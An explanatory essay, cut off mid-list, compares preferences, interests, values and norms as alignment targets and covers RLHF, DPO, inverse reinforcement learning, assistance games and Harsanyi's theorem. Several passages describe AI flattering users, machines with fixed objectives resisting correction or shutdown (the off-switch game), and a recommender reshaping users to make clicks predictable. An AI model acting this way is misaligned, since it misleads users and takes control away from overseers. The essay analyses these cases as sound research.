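# Preferences, interests or norms: what AI should learn when it learns human values

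## Preferences, interests, values and norms, and how AI learns from people

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act reliably in line with human values. "Human values" is too vague to program, so researchers substitute something more definite, most often preferences. People compare two answers, rate a reply or pick a route, and an algorithm uses the records to infer what they want. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) call this the field's dominant practice and argue against it. The alternatives are people's interests (what is good for them), the values they judge by, and the norms they hold one another to. The choice matters because an AI can reply differently to the same request depending on which of these it learns.

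### A weak job application

Suppose a man has written a poor application letter for a job he badly wants. It repeats the advertisement, gives no example of his work and misspells the employer's name. The night before the deadline, he pastes it into an AI assistant and asks the assistant to tell him it is great.

He prefers praise to criticism, at least tonight. It is in his interest to get the job, and so to hear about the misspelling while he can still fix it. Several values also bear on the reply. Honesty counts against the praise, kindness against a brutal list of faults, and respect for his autonomy against a lecture he did not ask for. There are also norms for people who advise on applications, and a careers adviser breaks them if she calls a bad letter excellent, even if the client leaves happy.

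Small changes to the story can change his preference, his interest or the norm separately. If he sent the application an hour ago, criticism can no longer help him with this job, so hearing it is less in his interest, but the praise would be just as false. If he asks his mother instead of an adviser, his preference and interest stay the same but the norm changes, since few people blame a mother for saying that any employer would be lucky to have him. If he asks for harsh comments, his preference matches his interest and the assistant's problem mostly goes away. Most everyday requests are probably like that, which is one reason methods built on preferences work as well as they do.

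### What the four words mean

A preference is a person's ranking of one option over another. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that people read the word in three ways: as a disposition to choose one option, as a liking for it, or as a judgment in its favour, all things considered. The applicant shows the difference. Given two replies side by side, he would click on the flattering one, and he would enjoy it more. Asked a week later which reply was better on the whole, he might well name the critical one. A log of clicks records the disposition, a satisfaction score comes closer to the liking, and neither need match the judgment. Researchers also sort preferences by how they learn of them. A revealed preference is one they infer from what someone chooses; a stated preference is one that the person reports when asked. (Many psychologists think that people often construct the preference in the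 course of answering.)

An interest is something that is good for a person, whether or not they prefer it. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, equates interests with well-being and notes that the most common accounts of well-being include goods such as health, security, education, autonomy, social relationships and a sense of self-worth. Some philosophers hold instead that well-being consists only of satisfying one's desires, which would make a person's interests nearly the same as their preferences.

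Social theorists also use "interest" to mean a stake that explains someone's conduct. Someone who says that landlords oppose rent control because of their interests is explaining their opposition by what they stand to gain. In this sense, a company that sells an AI assistant has an interest in pleasing customers so that they renew their subscriptions, which might explain why the assistant flatters them. That explanation doesn't settle whether flattery is good for the customers. The debate about what AI should learn is mostly about what is good for a person, so "stake" is the clearer word for the explanatory sense.

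A value is a standard, such as honesty or beauty, that a person uses to judge options and that can give a reason for a preference. Many value words express what philosophers call thick concepts. "Cruel" and "helpful" both describe and evaluate an act, whereas "better" only ranks it. To judge whether a reply was helpful, someone has to work out what the person who received it was trying to do and whether the reply furthered that aim. A ranking of reply A over reply B includes neither judgment.

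A norm is a standard of conduct for a kind of situation or role, which people uphold by approving and disapproving of one another. Norms often belong to a practice, a shared and learned way of doing something that gives the acts within it their purpose. In the practice of applying for a job, for example, everyone who takes part knows that covering letters present applicants in a favourable way, so a recruiter discounts "I am passionate about logistics" and does not count it as a lie. An assistant that had learned a norm of honesty without learning the practice might delete the sentence as dishonest.

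### Three senses of "basic"

Someone who calls one of these the basic unit may mean that it comes first in explaining what people do, that it is what we measure first, or that it determines what AI ought to do. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues draw a similar distinction when they object to treating preferences as "ontologically, epistemologically, or normatively basic".

A person can consistently hold one of these claims and reject the others. A market researcher may start from stated preferences because a questionnaire can collect them, without any view about what causes them. Supporters of the theory of appropriateness, who explain conduct by people's sense of what suits their role and situation, could still want AI to serve interests. Preferentism, the view that preferences adequately represent human values and that AI should satisfy them, includes claims about explanation and about what AI ought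 to do, and evidence for the first kind does not by itself support the second. Gabriel argues that this is generally so because people can be mistaken in what they do and believe, so we cannot learn what is right from studying their choices alone.

### Utility functions

Preferentist methods need preferences in numerical form. A utility function provides this by assigning higher numbers to preferred outcomes. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that such a function exists for anyone whose preferences among gambles (outcomes that come with probabilities) obey four axioms.

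- Completeness: the person can compare any two gambles, and either prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if he prefers A to B and B to C, he prefers A to C.
- Continuity: preferences shift smoothly with probability. If he ranks a job offer above an interview and an interview above a rejection, then some chance of the offer, with rejection otherwise, is exactly as good to him as the certain interview.
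- Independence: mixing the same third outcome into both options, with the same probability, does not change their order. If he prefers an interview at firm A to one at firm B, he also prefers "heads A, tails nothing" to "heads B, tails nothing".

The continuity axiom makes it possible to assign these numbers. Suppose an offer has a utility of 1 and a rejection 0. If the applicant is indifferent between a guaranteed interview and a gamble with a 60% chance of the offer and a 40% chance of rejection, the interview has a utility of 0.6. A coin toss between offer and rejection has an expected utility (the average of the utilities, weighted by probability) of 0.5, so the theorem implies that he will take the interview. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, and 0 and 100 would work as well. The numbers therefore represent only the applicant's ranking of gambles, and the theorem gives no way to compare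 his 0.6 with another person's.

Critics dispute completeness more than any other axiom. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone who must either stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty or emigrate to a country with material security and no political freedom. This person may prefer neither option without being indifferent, since adding a small sum of money to one option would not make them prefer it. A single utility function cannot represent such a gap in someone's preferences.

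AI researchers mostly work with reward functions, which are closely related to utility functions. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and adjusts itself to collect more reward. The reward is a number attached to each step, and the sum over all steps serves as the utility. Scoring each step separately limits what a reward function can express. The worth of keeping a promise, for example, depends on what someone said earlier, so a reward for the present step can express it only if the description of the present includes the relevant past.

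### From utility to choices

Real people do not always pick the option with the highest utility, and the standard model allows for this with noise. The Boltzmann choice rule, which takes its name from a distribution in physics, makes the probability of a choice c grow exponentially with its expected utility, EU(c):

P(c) ∝ exp(β × EU(c))

The symbol β stands for how closely choices track utility. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows without limit he always takes the best option. For two options, A and B, the rule becomes the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952:

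P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (U(A) − U(B))))

If β = 1 and the candid reply has a reward 1 point higher than the flattering one, the predicted share for the candid reply is 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference in points predicts how often one player beats another.

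The formula's predictions depend only on the gap between the two replies' rewards, so adding 10 points to both changes nothing. Because the formula multiplies that gap by β, a 73% share could come from a strong preference expressed carelessly or a mild one expressed with care. People who train reward models usually set β to 1, so differences in care show up as differences in reward. The Boltzmann rule also handles near-duplicates badly. If the applicant is evenly torn between praise and candour, adding a second, almost identical piece of praise cuts candour's predicted share from a half to a third.

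Economists use the same formula but interpret the noise differently. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of how economists and computer scientists infer preferences, explain that economic models assume the person always chooses optimally, based on information the observer can only partly see. Economists may therefore see a good reason that went unrecorded where AI researchers often see error. Choice data alone will often fit both interpretations.

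### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns human comparisons into a reward, then trains an AI system to maximize it. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes RLHF as the dominant approach to aligning large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

Christiano and colleagues applied the method to simulated robots and video games. They showed contractors pairs of one- or two-second clips and asked which was better. Contractors spent three to five seconds on an average pair, and about an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. To allow for mistakes, the researchers assumed a 10% chance that a contractor answered at random, which lowers the prediction for a gap of 1 from 73% to 71% and caps all predictions at 95%. Contractors could also call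 two clips equal or say they could not compare them. The researchers left the incomparable pairs out of the data, so the reward model was not trained on any evidence against completeness that those pairs provided.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the method to OpenAI's language model GPT-3 in three steps, with a team of about 40 contractors.

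1. Contractors wrote model answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This set held about 13,000 prompts.
2. Contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, for some 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons. From these the researchers fitted a reward model, which scores an answer so that the gap between two scores predicts, by the Bradley–Terry formula, which one a contractor would choose.
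3. The language model then wrote answers to about 31,000 further prompts, and reinforcement learning pushed it towards higher scores. A penalty kept it close to the model from step 1, because the reward model is unreliable on text unlike the text it has seen.

The annotators preferred the answers of a version of the resulting model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

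Ouyang and colleagues say they aligned the model to the "stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their contractors and themselves. In the job application example, the applicant would have no say. A contractor would read his request, guess what he meant and rank the replies under written instructions. Those instructions put helpfulness to the user first for the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first for the final evaluation. The same contractor might therefore rank praise highest for the training data and candour highest for the final evaluation, without any change in his own preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that such labels are judgments of how well an answer meets a standard, and that RLHF in practice teaches the norms of a role, though it is described as learning preferences.

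Ghafouri and colleagues list the method's assumptions: each annotator has a preference about the answers, the task captures it, and pooling the labels recovers the true signal where annotators disagree. Annotators often disagree. In the OpenAI project, two contractors agreed on 72.6% of comparisons. That rate would result if all annotators shared one ranking and each got it right about 84% of the time, or if 84% of them firmly held one view and 16% the opposite. The Bradley–Terry model treats these two cases the same way.

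### Direct preference optimisation

In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) found a way to use the same comparisons without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Each comparison consists of a prompt, the answer an annotator preferred and the answer they rejected.

The method rests on a piece of algebra. In RLHF the language model maximises reward minus a penalty for drifting from its starting point. Write λ for the weight of that penalty (the paper's own symbol is β, but this is a different quantity from the β of the choice rule). The best possible model under this objective gives each answer its old probability multiplied by exp(reward/λ), and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

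reward = λ × log(new probability / old probability) + a term that depends only on the prompt

The last term is hard to compute, but it is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula takes the difference. The formula then predicts the annotator's choice from the language model's own probabilities, and training adjusts those probabilities until the predictions fit the labels. Suppose λ = 0.1 and the model has doubled the probability of the candid reply and halved that of the flattering one. The implied reward gap is then 0.14, and the formula predicts that annotators will choose the candid reply 53% of the time. If they choose it more often, training pushes the probabilities further apart.

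The procedure is simpler than RLHF and, in tests by Rafailov and colleagues on models of up to 6 billion parameters, did as well or better. It relies on the same assumptions about people and has the same limitation. The part of the reward that depends only on the prompt cancels out, so comparing two answers to one prompt doesn't show whether both were good or both were bad.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

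Inverse reinforcement learning learns from what people do rather than asking them for judgments. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, define the task as extracting a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior". The data are demonstrations, each a sequence of situations and the actions a person took in them. *Towards Sample-Efficiency and Generalization of Transfer and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a literature review, describes the usual procedure. The researcher models the environment without specifying the reward, then chooses a form for the reward with adjustable weights, for example on a driver's speed, safety and comfort. The algorithm works out how someone with those weights would behave, compares this with the demonstrations, adjusts the weights to reduce the difference, and repeats until the two are close. An AI system can then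 train on the recovered reward, which plain imitation would not provide, and act in situations that no demonstrator faced.

The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of comes from Google Maps. Its engineers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips. The result showed how travellers weigh traffic and distance against hills, safety and scenery, and the quality of recommended routes improved by 16 to 24%.

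The method makes the demanding assumption that people maximise expected reward, given their beliefs about what their actions will bring about, so an error in the assumed beliefs leads to an error about their preferences. Even when the assumption holds, several reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal, which is why *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, calls the problem "inherently ill-posed". A reward of zero everywhere, for example, fits any behaviour. The applicant's request for praise could come from a wish for comfort, a wish for courage to press "send", or a mistaken belief that the letter is good and needs only a second opinion. An assistant that inferred a wish for comfort would answer differently from one that inferred the mistaken belief.

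### What AI could align with

All three methods begin with choices or judgments but don't settle what an AI system should do with them. Gabriel distinguishes six possible targets. The middle column of the table applies each target to the job application, and the difficulties listed in the table come from Gabriel.

| Target | What the assistant does for the applicant | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Says that the letter is great, as told | Literal obedience misses the point: King Midas got exactly what he asked for |
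| Expressed intentions | Works out that he wants encouragement before he applies, and gives it | People can intend things that are misinformed, irrational or harmful |
| Revealed preferences | Flatters him, if his past behaviour shows that he picks flattery | People choose things that harm them, wish harm on others, and come to want less when they have had little |
| Informed preferences | Says what he would want to hear if he knew how recruiters will read the letter | Someone must correct the preferences he actually shows, and a fully informed person may still want to harm himself or others |
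| Interests | Points out the faults and helps him to mend them | What is good for one person may wrong another, as theft does |
| Values | Does what it morally ought to do, by the lights of the individual or society | People disagree about which values count and who may choose them |

For this applicant, an AI would give nearly the same reply whether it followed his informed preferences or his interests. The replies would differ if he knew exactly how bad the letter was and still wanted only a kind word.

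Gabriel favours principles that combine several of these targets, such as letting people direct an AI system as they wish within limits that protect others. He uses "values" to mean moral beliefs that should govern what AI does, which is narrower than the standards of judgment defined above. Norms have no row of their own because he counts a community's shared moral ideals among its values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues in effect add one when they propose aligning a general-purpose assistant with the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant would admit that it is unsure what the applicant wants, respect values of his that are more fundamental than tonight's request, and leave the decision to him.

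## The case for preferences

Defenders of preferentism would also leave the final decision to the job applicant. They reason that if the decision is his, an AI system that works for him should aim at what he prefers. The computer scientist Stuart Russell argued for this position at length in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He uses "preferences" to mean much more than clicks or ratings. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) equates a person's objectives with their "preferences among lotteries over complete futures", that is, their ranking of gambles in which each possible outcome is everything that happens from now on.

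### Four arguments

The most familiar argument for preferences is respect for people's own judgment. Russell writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that people are entitled to pursue their own objectives and that machines are not, so machines should pursue ours. Suppose a surgeon turns down a better-paid post to live near her elderly father. An adviser with a list of what is good for people might count the lost income against her choice. A preferentist would treat the choice as strong evidence that staying is right for her, because she knows what her father means to her and the adviser does not. The argument is weaker for the applicant, who doesn't know how recruiters will read his letter.

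Preferences also let a machine stay neutral between rival theories of the good. A nun and a professional poker player disagree about what makes a life go well, and a machine could help both without deciding who is right. When Noema's *Human-Compatible AI* objected that no single set of values suits all peoples, Russell replied that nobody he knows of in alignment research plans to put "a single universal set of human 'values'" into a machine. This neutrality has limits. The nun may believe that God's commands bind her whatever anyone prefers, and a machine that learns preferences would record this as a strong preference for obedience. It could still serve her well, but it would not represent her view as she understands it.

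A more technical argument relies on representation theorems, such as von Neumann and Morgenstern's, which show that consistent preferences can be represented by a utility function. A machine that maximises this function can work out how much risk to take on the person's behalf, what to give up when two aims conflict, and whether a question is worth interrupting the person for. A list of interests or a code of norms doesn't include the weights needed for these decisions unless someone adds them.

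Finally, preferences can be about many things, including strangers, how others behave and what happens after one's own death. The applicant may want the job only if he gets it honestly, and a voter may want a fair election more than a win for her party. Because Russell's preferences range over complete futures, they can include whether people keep promises and follow rules along the way. So the common complaint that preferentism assumes people are selfish is mistaken.

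### Russell's three principles

Russell contrasts his proposal with what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people specify an objective and a machine pursues it. People rarely manage to specify their objectives completely, and a capable machine with a faulty objective may resist attempts to correct it. Russell gives the example of software that selects social media posts. Its designers tell it to maximise clicks, and it can do so by changing users until their clicks are easier to predict.

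He proposes three principles instead:

1. The machine's only aim is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
2. It starts out uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them.

Russell uses "behaviour" broadly, to include commands, requests, permissions, failures to act, and even the artefacts and social structures that people have built. He does not assume that people always choose what they prefer. He points out that a machine that took every move in a chess game as rational might conclude that the loser wanted to lose. The machine therefore needs a model of how people think, including the mistakes they make.

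### Assistance games

Russell and his colleagues make these principles precise in the assistance game, originally called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. A human and a machine act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the human knows how the reward depends on what happens. The machine starts with a probability for each reward function the human might have and updates these probabilities as it watches her act. She knows that the machine is learning from her, so she may choose her actions partly to teach it, whereas the demonstrator in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning behaves as if nobody were watching.

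Russell gives an example in slides that the Future of Life Institute (2019) published. A human can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each, and then a robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. The human values a paperclip at 49 cents and a staple at 51 cents. The robot knows that the two values add up to a dollar, but treats every split as equally likely. If she were acting alone, she would make two staples, worth $1.02. The robot would infer from this that she much prefers staples and make 90 more, for a total of $46.92. If she makes one of each, she gives up 2 cents, but the robot infers that she values them about equally and makes 50 of each, for a total of $51. An observer who read her choice as a plain revealed preference would wrongly conclude that she was indifferent. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explains that what the machine should infer from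 an action depends on the human's whole strategy for choosing actions.

### Why uncertainty gives a machine a reason to defer

A machine with a fixed objective has a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it can't achieve the objective once it is off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, show how uncertainty about the objective can remove that reason. Their robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the human to let it proceed or switch it off.

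Suppose an assistant has rewritten the applicant's letter and could submit it immediately. It assigns a 60% chance that submitting is worth +10 to him and a 40% chance that it is worth −10, perhaps because the new letter claims experience he lacks. Submitting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the assistant shows him the letter first and he always decides correctly, he approves it in the good case and stops it in the bad one. Letting him overrule it is therefore worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, which is 4 more than submitting immediately. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, with a rational human, waiting is never worse than acting immediately or doing nothing, and that it is strictly better whenever the machine assigns some probability to its plan being good and some to its being bad. The human's decision gives the machine information about what the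 human wants, and in the basic game, waiting for this information does not reduce the payoff.

People make mistakes, which weakens the result. If the applicant decides correctly with probability q, waiting is worth 10q − 4, which beats submitting only if q is above 60%. If the assistant were 95% sure of the new letter, the applicant would have to be right more than 95% of the time for waiting to be better. In this simple case, the machine defers only if the person's chance of being right is higher than its own confidence. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this is sometimes right, since a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. But a machine that is wrongly certain would treat a competent adult the same way. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) adds that too much uncertainty is also a problem, because a machine that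 keeps checking with people becomes too inefficient to be useful. Deference in this model therefore depends on how well the machine judges its own knowledge and the person's competence.

### Solving assistance games

For years, researchers could solve only tiny assistance games, often with about ten possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) studied a much larger one in the video game Minecraft. A player builds a house from a blueprint that the assistant can't see. With 11 × 10 × 10 positions and ten types of block, there are more than 10^400 possible goals. The player and the assistant both gain a point each time either of them correctly places or removes a block, and both lose one for each mistake.

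The method separates prediction from action. A neural network uses the play so far to predict which block belongs in each position and what the human will do next. A search procedure adapted from AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go, then tests possible moves against those predictions. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm that had to learn both skills at once barely helped, because most of its early guesses lost points and it learned to build very little.

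With a simulated human, the AssistanceZero assistant built about 26% of the house and cut the human's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate an expert human helper built about 3%. Sixteen people then built houses alone, with each assistant, and with a human expert. They rated the AssistanceZero assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, the imitation-trained assistant 1.7 and the expert 4.0, and they needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. The AssistanceZero assistant also learned from corrections. When a player broke one or two misplaced blocks, it removed others like them. The experiment did not include a full RLHF assistant, because people would struggle to rate single moves such as a step to the left. It therefore doesn't show that assistance games work better than RLHF.

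The results also depended on how the researchers modelled the human. They trained some simulated players to maximise reward, including one with the noisy rationality that preference learning usually assumes. These players finished about 96% of a house in five minutes, while real people finished 42%, and the assistants trained with them did worst. The assistants that did best were trained with simulated players that combined planning with imitation of real people.

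*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies the framework to assistants built on language models. Its system writes down several guesses about what a user wants, gives each a weight, and simulates how the user would answer a possible question. It asks the question only if it expects the answer to improve its final action by enough to outweigh the burden on the user. In a test on household tasks, it satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, against 44% for a model trained specifically to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. Ordinary reasoning models asked for clarification less often the more they reasoned. The users were language models with a fixed intention, so real users who are unsure what they want may be harder to help. Tan Zhi-Xuan, the first author of *Beyond Preferences in AI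 Alignment*, helped design the system, so a critic of preferentism can evidently still find assistance games useful.

Learning to assist also has theoretical limits. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a human and an assistant who play many rounds of a game. They give efficient learning methods under which the pair's average reward eventually reaches at least 1 − 1/e, about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. They also prove that no efficient method can guarantee a higher share unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. The guarantee requires the human to follow a prescribed learning method, which real people may not do. It allows preferences to change from round to round, but only if the changes don't depend on the interaction. When the changes do depend on it,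 the researchers find fundamental limits on learning to assist well.

That restriction matters because Russell himself thinks experience changes what people prefer. He asks whether a machine should serve the person of 2022, the person of 2035 or some average of the two, and he worries that it could gradually make people's preferences easier to satisfy. The basic assistance game gives the human one fixed reward function, so it doesn't address either problem.

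### Harsanyi's theorem and more than one person

A machine that affects several people needs some way to combine their preferences. The economist John Harsanyi published the best-known result on this in 1955. His aggregation theorem has three premises:

- Each person's preferences among gambles obey the axioms of expected utility.
- The ranking that society, or a machine acting for it, uses obeys the same axioms.
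- If everyone is indifferent between two gambles, society is indifferent too. (A stronger version, the Pareto principle, adds that society prefers whatever everyone prefers.)

These three premises imply that society's utility is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities. The third premise means that society's utility for a gamble can depend only on the individuals' utilities for it. The other two mean that each utility for a gamble, whether society's or an individual's, is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its outcomes. Only a weighted sum, possibly with a constant added, meets both conditions.

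The theorem therefore rules out some other ways of combining preferences, such as always favouring the worst-off person. It has consequences that many people dislike. For example, if two patients with equal weights need the same kidney and would gain the same utility from it, giving it to one of them outright is exactly as good as tossing a coin. Anyone who thinks the coin toss is fairer has to reject one of the premises, most plausibly the premise that society's preferences obey the axioms.

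The theorem does not determine the weights. If we double all of Ann's utility numbers, they still represent the same preferences, but she now counts twice as much unless we halve her weight. Comparing one person's gains with another's therefore takes a further judgment. The premises also do not establish that the numbers measure how well people's lives go. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* notes that this gap has become known as "the standard objection". Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) recount that the economist Amartya Sen considered the theorem hardly relevant to social ethics. The standard objection matters less to a preferentist who wants to satisfy preferences and makes no claim about well-being, but that preferentist still needs a way to set the weights.

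People also disagree about facts. Suppose Ann and Ben share a robot, and Ann thinks there is a 90% chance of rain tomorrow while Ben thinks there is a 10% chance. They could split the robot's time equally, or agree that it will work only for Ann if it rains and only for Ben if it stays dry. Both prefer the second plan because each expects to get 90% of the robot's time, although one of them will get nothing. Critch, Russell and Desai proved in 2018 that when people's beliefs differ, the weights shift towards those whose predictions come true. The slides from the Future of Life Institute also state this general result. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler avoid it by weakening the third premise so that unanimity counts only when people agree on the relevant probabilities. Society's utilities are then a weighted sum of individual utilities, and its beliefs are a weighted average of individual beliefs.

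Economists have also relaxed the completeness axiom. In *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, Danan, Gajdos and Tallon represent each person by a set of utility functions, any of which might fit, and still derive a generalised weighted sum. In *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, Kurata and Nakamura (2026) reach a similar result with a principle that respects agreement even when some people reserve judgment. So even if people can't rank every pair of options, a machine may still be able to aggregate their preferences.

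### What preferentism has to assume

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues divide preferentism into four theses, which they describe as a cluster of views rather than a single theory. A person can accept some of the theses without the others, and Russell does not need all four in full.

| Thesis | What it claims | Does Russell need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Rational choice theory as a description | People's behaviour approximately maximises the satisfaction of preferences, which a utility function can represent | Partly: he needs preferences that leave traces in behaviour, but accepts that behaviour often fails to satisfy them |
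| Expected utility theory as a standard | Rational agents maximise expected utility, and people should design and analyse AI by this standard | Yes for the machine, which maximises expected satisfaction while unsure what people want |
| Preference matching for one person | An AI system aligned with one person acts to satisfy that person's preferences as fully as possible | Yes, it is his first principle |
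| Preference aggregation for several people | An AI system aligned with several people acts to satisfy their combined preferences as fully as possible | Yes in some form, though he treats the method of combining them as an open problem |

Russell can therefore accept much evidence that people choose badly. It would be much harder for him to accommodate evidence that people often have no stable ranking behind their choices, because the machine in an assistance game would be trying to learn a ranking that didn't exist.

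Many alignment researchers rely on preferences without defending any of these theses. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. Most of the papers did not define "values" and relied heavily on preferences as a substitute. The reviewers, who build on the critique by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, warn that this can reduce complex, culturally situated concepts to binary choices. A preferentist might answer that neutrality requires leaving "values" undefined. That would be a fair defence of authors who chose neutrality deliberately, but the review suggests that many never addressed the question.

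An online reader of *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* has defended expected utility theory against the paper's claim that an agent can be rational with incomplete preferences. The usual argument against this claim is a "money pump". Suppose someone can't rank staying in her country against emigrating. She holds an offer to stay with a £1,000 bonus, swaps it for a chance to emigrate, and then swaps that for staying without the bonus. She has no preference against either swap, yet she ends up £1,000 worse off. Zhi-Xuan, who co-wrote the paper, replied that she can plan ahead, aim for either the bonus or emigration, and never rank the two. The reader objected that an agent able to commit to its future choices would act just as if it had complete preferences, so the gaps would make no practical difference. But the reader agreed that AI tools with narrow, bounded tasks could work without a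 complete ranking, and found the paper's other arguments strong. The exchange concerns only the second of the four theses the paper argues against.

### Three replies to critics

Preferentists often answer counterexamples by idealising, so that the assistant serves the applicant's informed preferences instead of his actual ones. This handles factual mistakes well, but it works less well when someone's preferences conflict for other reasons, as when a man wants to gamble tonight and also wants to be a person who doesn't gamble. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) objects that preferences come in layers, and that it is unclear which layer should have authority. If the designers of an AI system choose the layer, they bring back some of the outside judgment that preferentism was meant to avoid. Letting the gambler choose fits the argument from respect better, but he may choose differently at night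 than he would the next morning.

Another reply is to improve the model of human error. Russell's chess player wanted to win but failed to see far enough ahead, and a machine with a model of how people plan can infer this. The Minecraft experiments support this reply, since more realistic models of people produced better assistants. However, the researchers had given each player a blueprint, so they knew which moves were mistakes. In ordinary life, a machine has no such record of what a person wants. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that any list of known biases may omit important ones, and that a machine trying to learn biases and preferences together may be unable to distinguish them using behaviour alone.

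Preferentists can also count norms among the things people prefer. Most people would rather live where others keep promises and wait their turn, and Russell's complete futures can include such conduct. He also suggests that people acquire many of their preferences by absorbing ones that explain the behaviour of those around them, which gives culture a large role. But a utility function over complete futures can fit almost any behaviour, including strict obedience to a rule. If preferentism allows every such function, it makes few predictions and gives a machine little guidance. If it also requires the continuity axiom, a large enough benefit can outweigh any norm. For example, if breaking a promise loses 5 points and brings 6 points of other benefits, the machine will break it. Some preferentists would accept that, since most people think a promise to meet for lunch should give way to a medical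 emergency. They would add that a machine can give a norm great weight without treating it as absolute.

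## The case for interests

People can have preferences, in Russell's broad sense, about strangers or about events after their own death, so satisfying those preferences can leave them no better off, or even worse off. The case for interests starts from this possibility, which means that an AI system meant to help people needs a different aim, or at least a way to tell which preferences to act on.

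### Preferences that do not benefit the person who has them

In a well-known example from the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984), you meet a stranger on a train who has a disease that may kill her, and you come to want very much for her to recover. You never see her again, and when she recovers years later, you never hear about it. The world now matches your preference, but it is hard to believe that your own life has gone better. Sacrifices raise the same problem. A mother who skips meals so that her children can eat gets the option she most prefers, but she is still hungry. The surgeon who stayed near her father may have done so because it made her happy, or because she thought she owed it to him even at the expense of her own happiness. An observer who saw only her choice could not tell which.

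Other preferences fail to benefit people because they rest on false beliefs. A patient with a cold may want antibiotics because he thinks they kill viruses. The antibiotics won't cure him and may upset his stomach. *Constructive Alignment* reports a similar pattern from its authors' earlier work on education, where mistaken folk theories shaped how students preferred to learn, and correcting the theories changed their preferences.

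Temptation can lead people to choose badly even when they have the facts right. Many people would rather have £110 in 31 days than £100 in 30 days, but some of the same people would take £100 today over £110 tomorrow. Economists call this present bias and have found it in saving, medical treatment and how people schedule unpleasant work. It matters for AI because a phone app gets most of its data at the moment of temptation, when users are choosing between another video now and a good night's sleep later.

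The most difficult cases involve what philosophers call adaptive preferences. Jon Elster named his 1983 book *Sour Grapes* after the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes, decides that they are sour and stops wanting them. In Elster's account, people adapt in this way without noticing. He contrasts them with people who deliberately train themselves to want less, as the Stoics advised, and with people who have tried both options and learned which they like. A rough test is to make the missing option available. If the fox would want the grapes as soon as someone put a ladder against the vine, his preference was adaptive.

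Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum used this idea to criticise economists who measure well-being by satisfaction. Sen argued that people who have been poor for a long time learn to want only what seems realistic, so their deprivation looks small when researchers ask how satisfied they are. Both philosophers discuss a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers said their health was poor or indifferent, but only 2.5% of the widows did, even though widows were a notably deprived group. Nussbaum also describes severely malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh who did not complain about their condition until a government programme encouraged them to think about it. They then began to demand clean water and electricity. The programme would have looked like a failure in a satisfaction survey because it made the women less satisfied.

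*Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026), a research brief from the Technical University of Munich, lists misinformed and adapted preferences among the reasons to doubt that preferences track well-being. An AI system can easily make adaptation worse. Suppose that after years of rejections, the job applicant now applies only for posts far below his training. A careers assistant that learned from his applications would recommend more such posts, and he might well give it the top rating.

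### Hausman's evidential view

The philosopher Daniel Hausman, who developed some of his arguments with the economist Michael McPherson, concludes that preferences are evidence of what is good for a person and do not constitute it. He uses "preference" in the all-things-considered sense, which takes in duties and other people's welfare. Given that usage, there is no reason why satisfying a preference must benefit the person who has it. But people's preferences are usually good evidence of their interests under three conditions:

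- They are trying to choose what is best for themselves.
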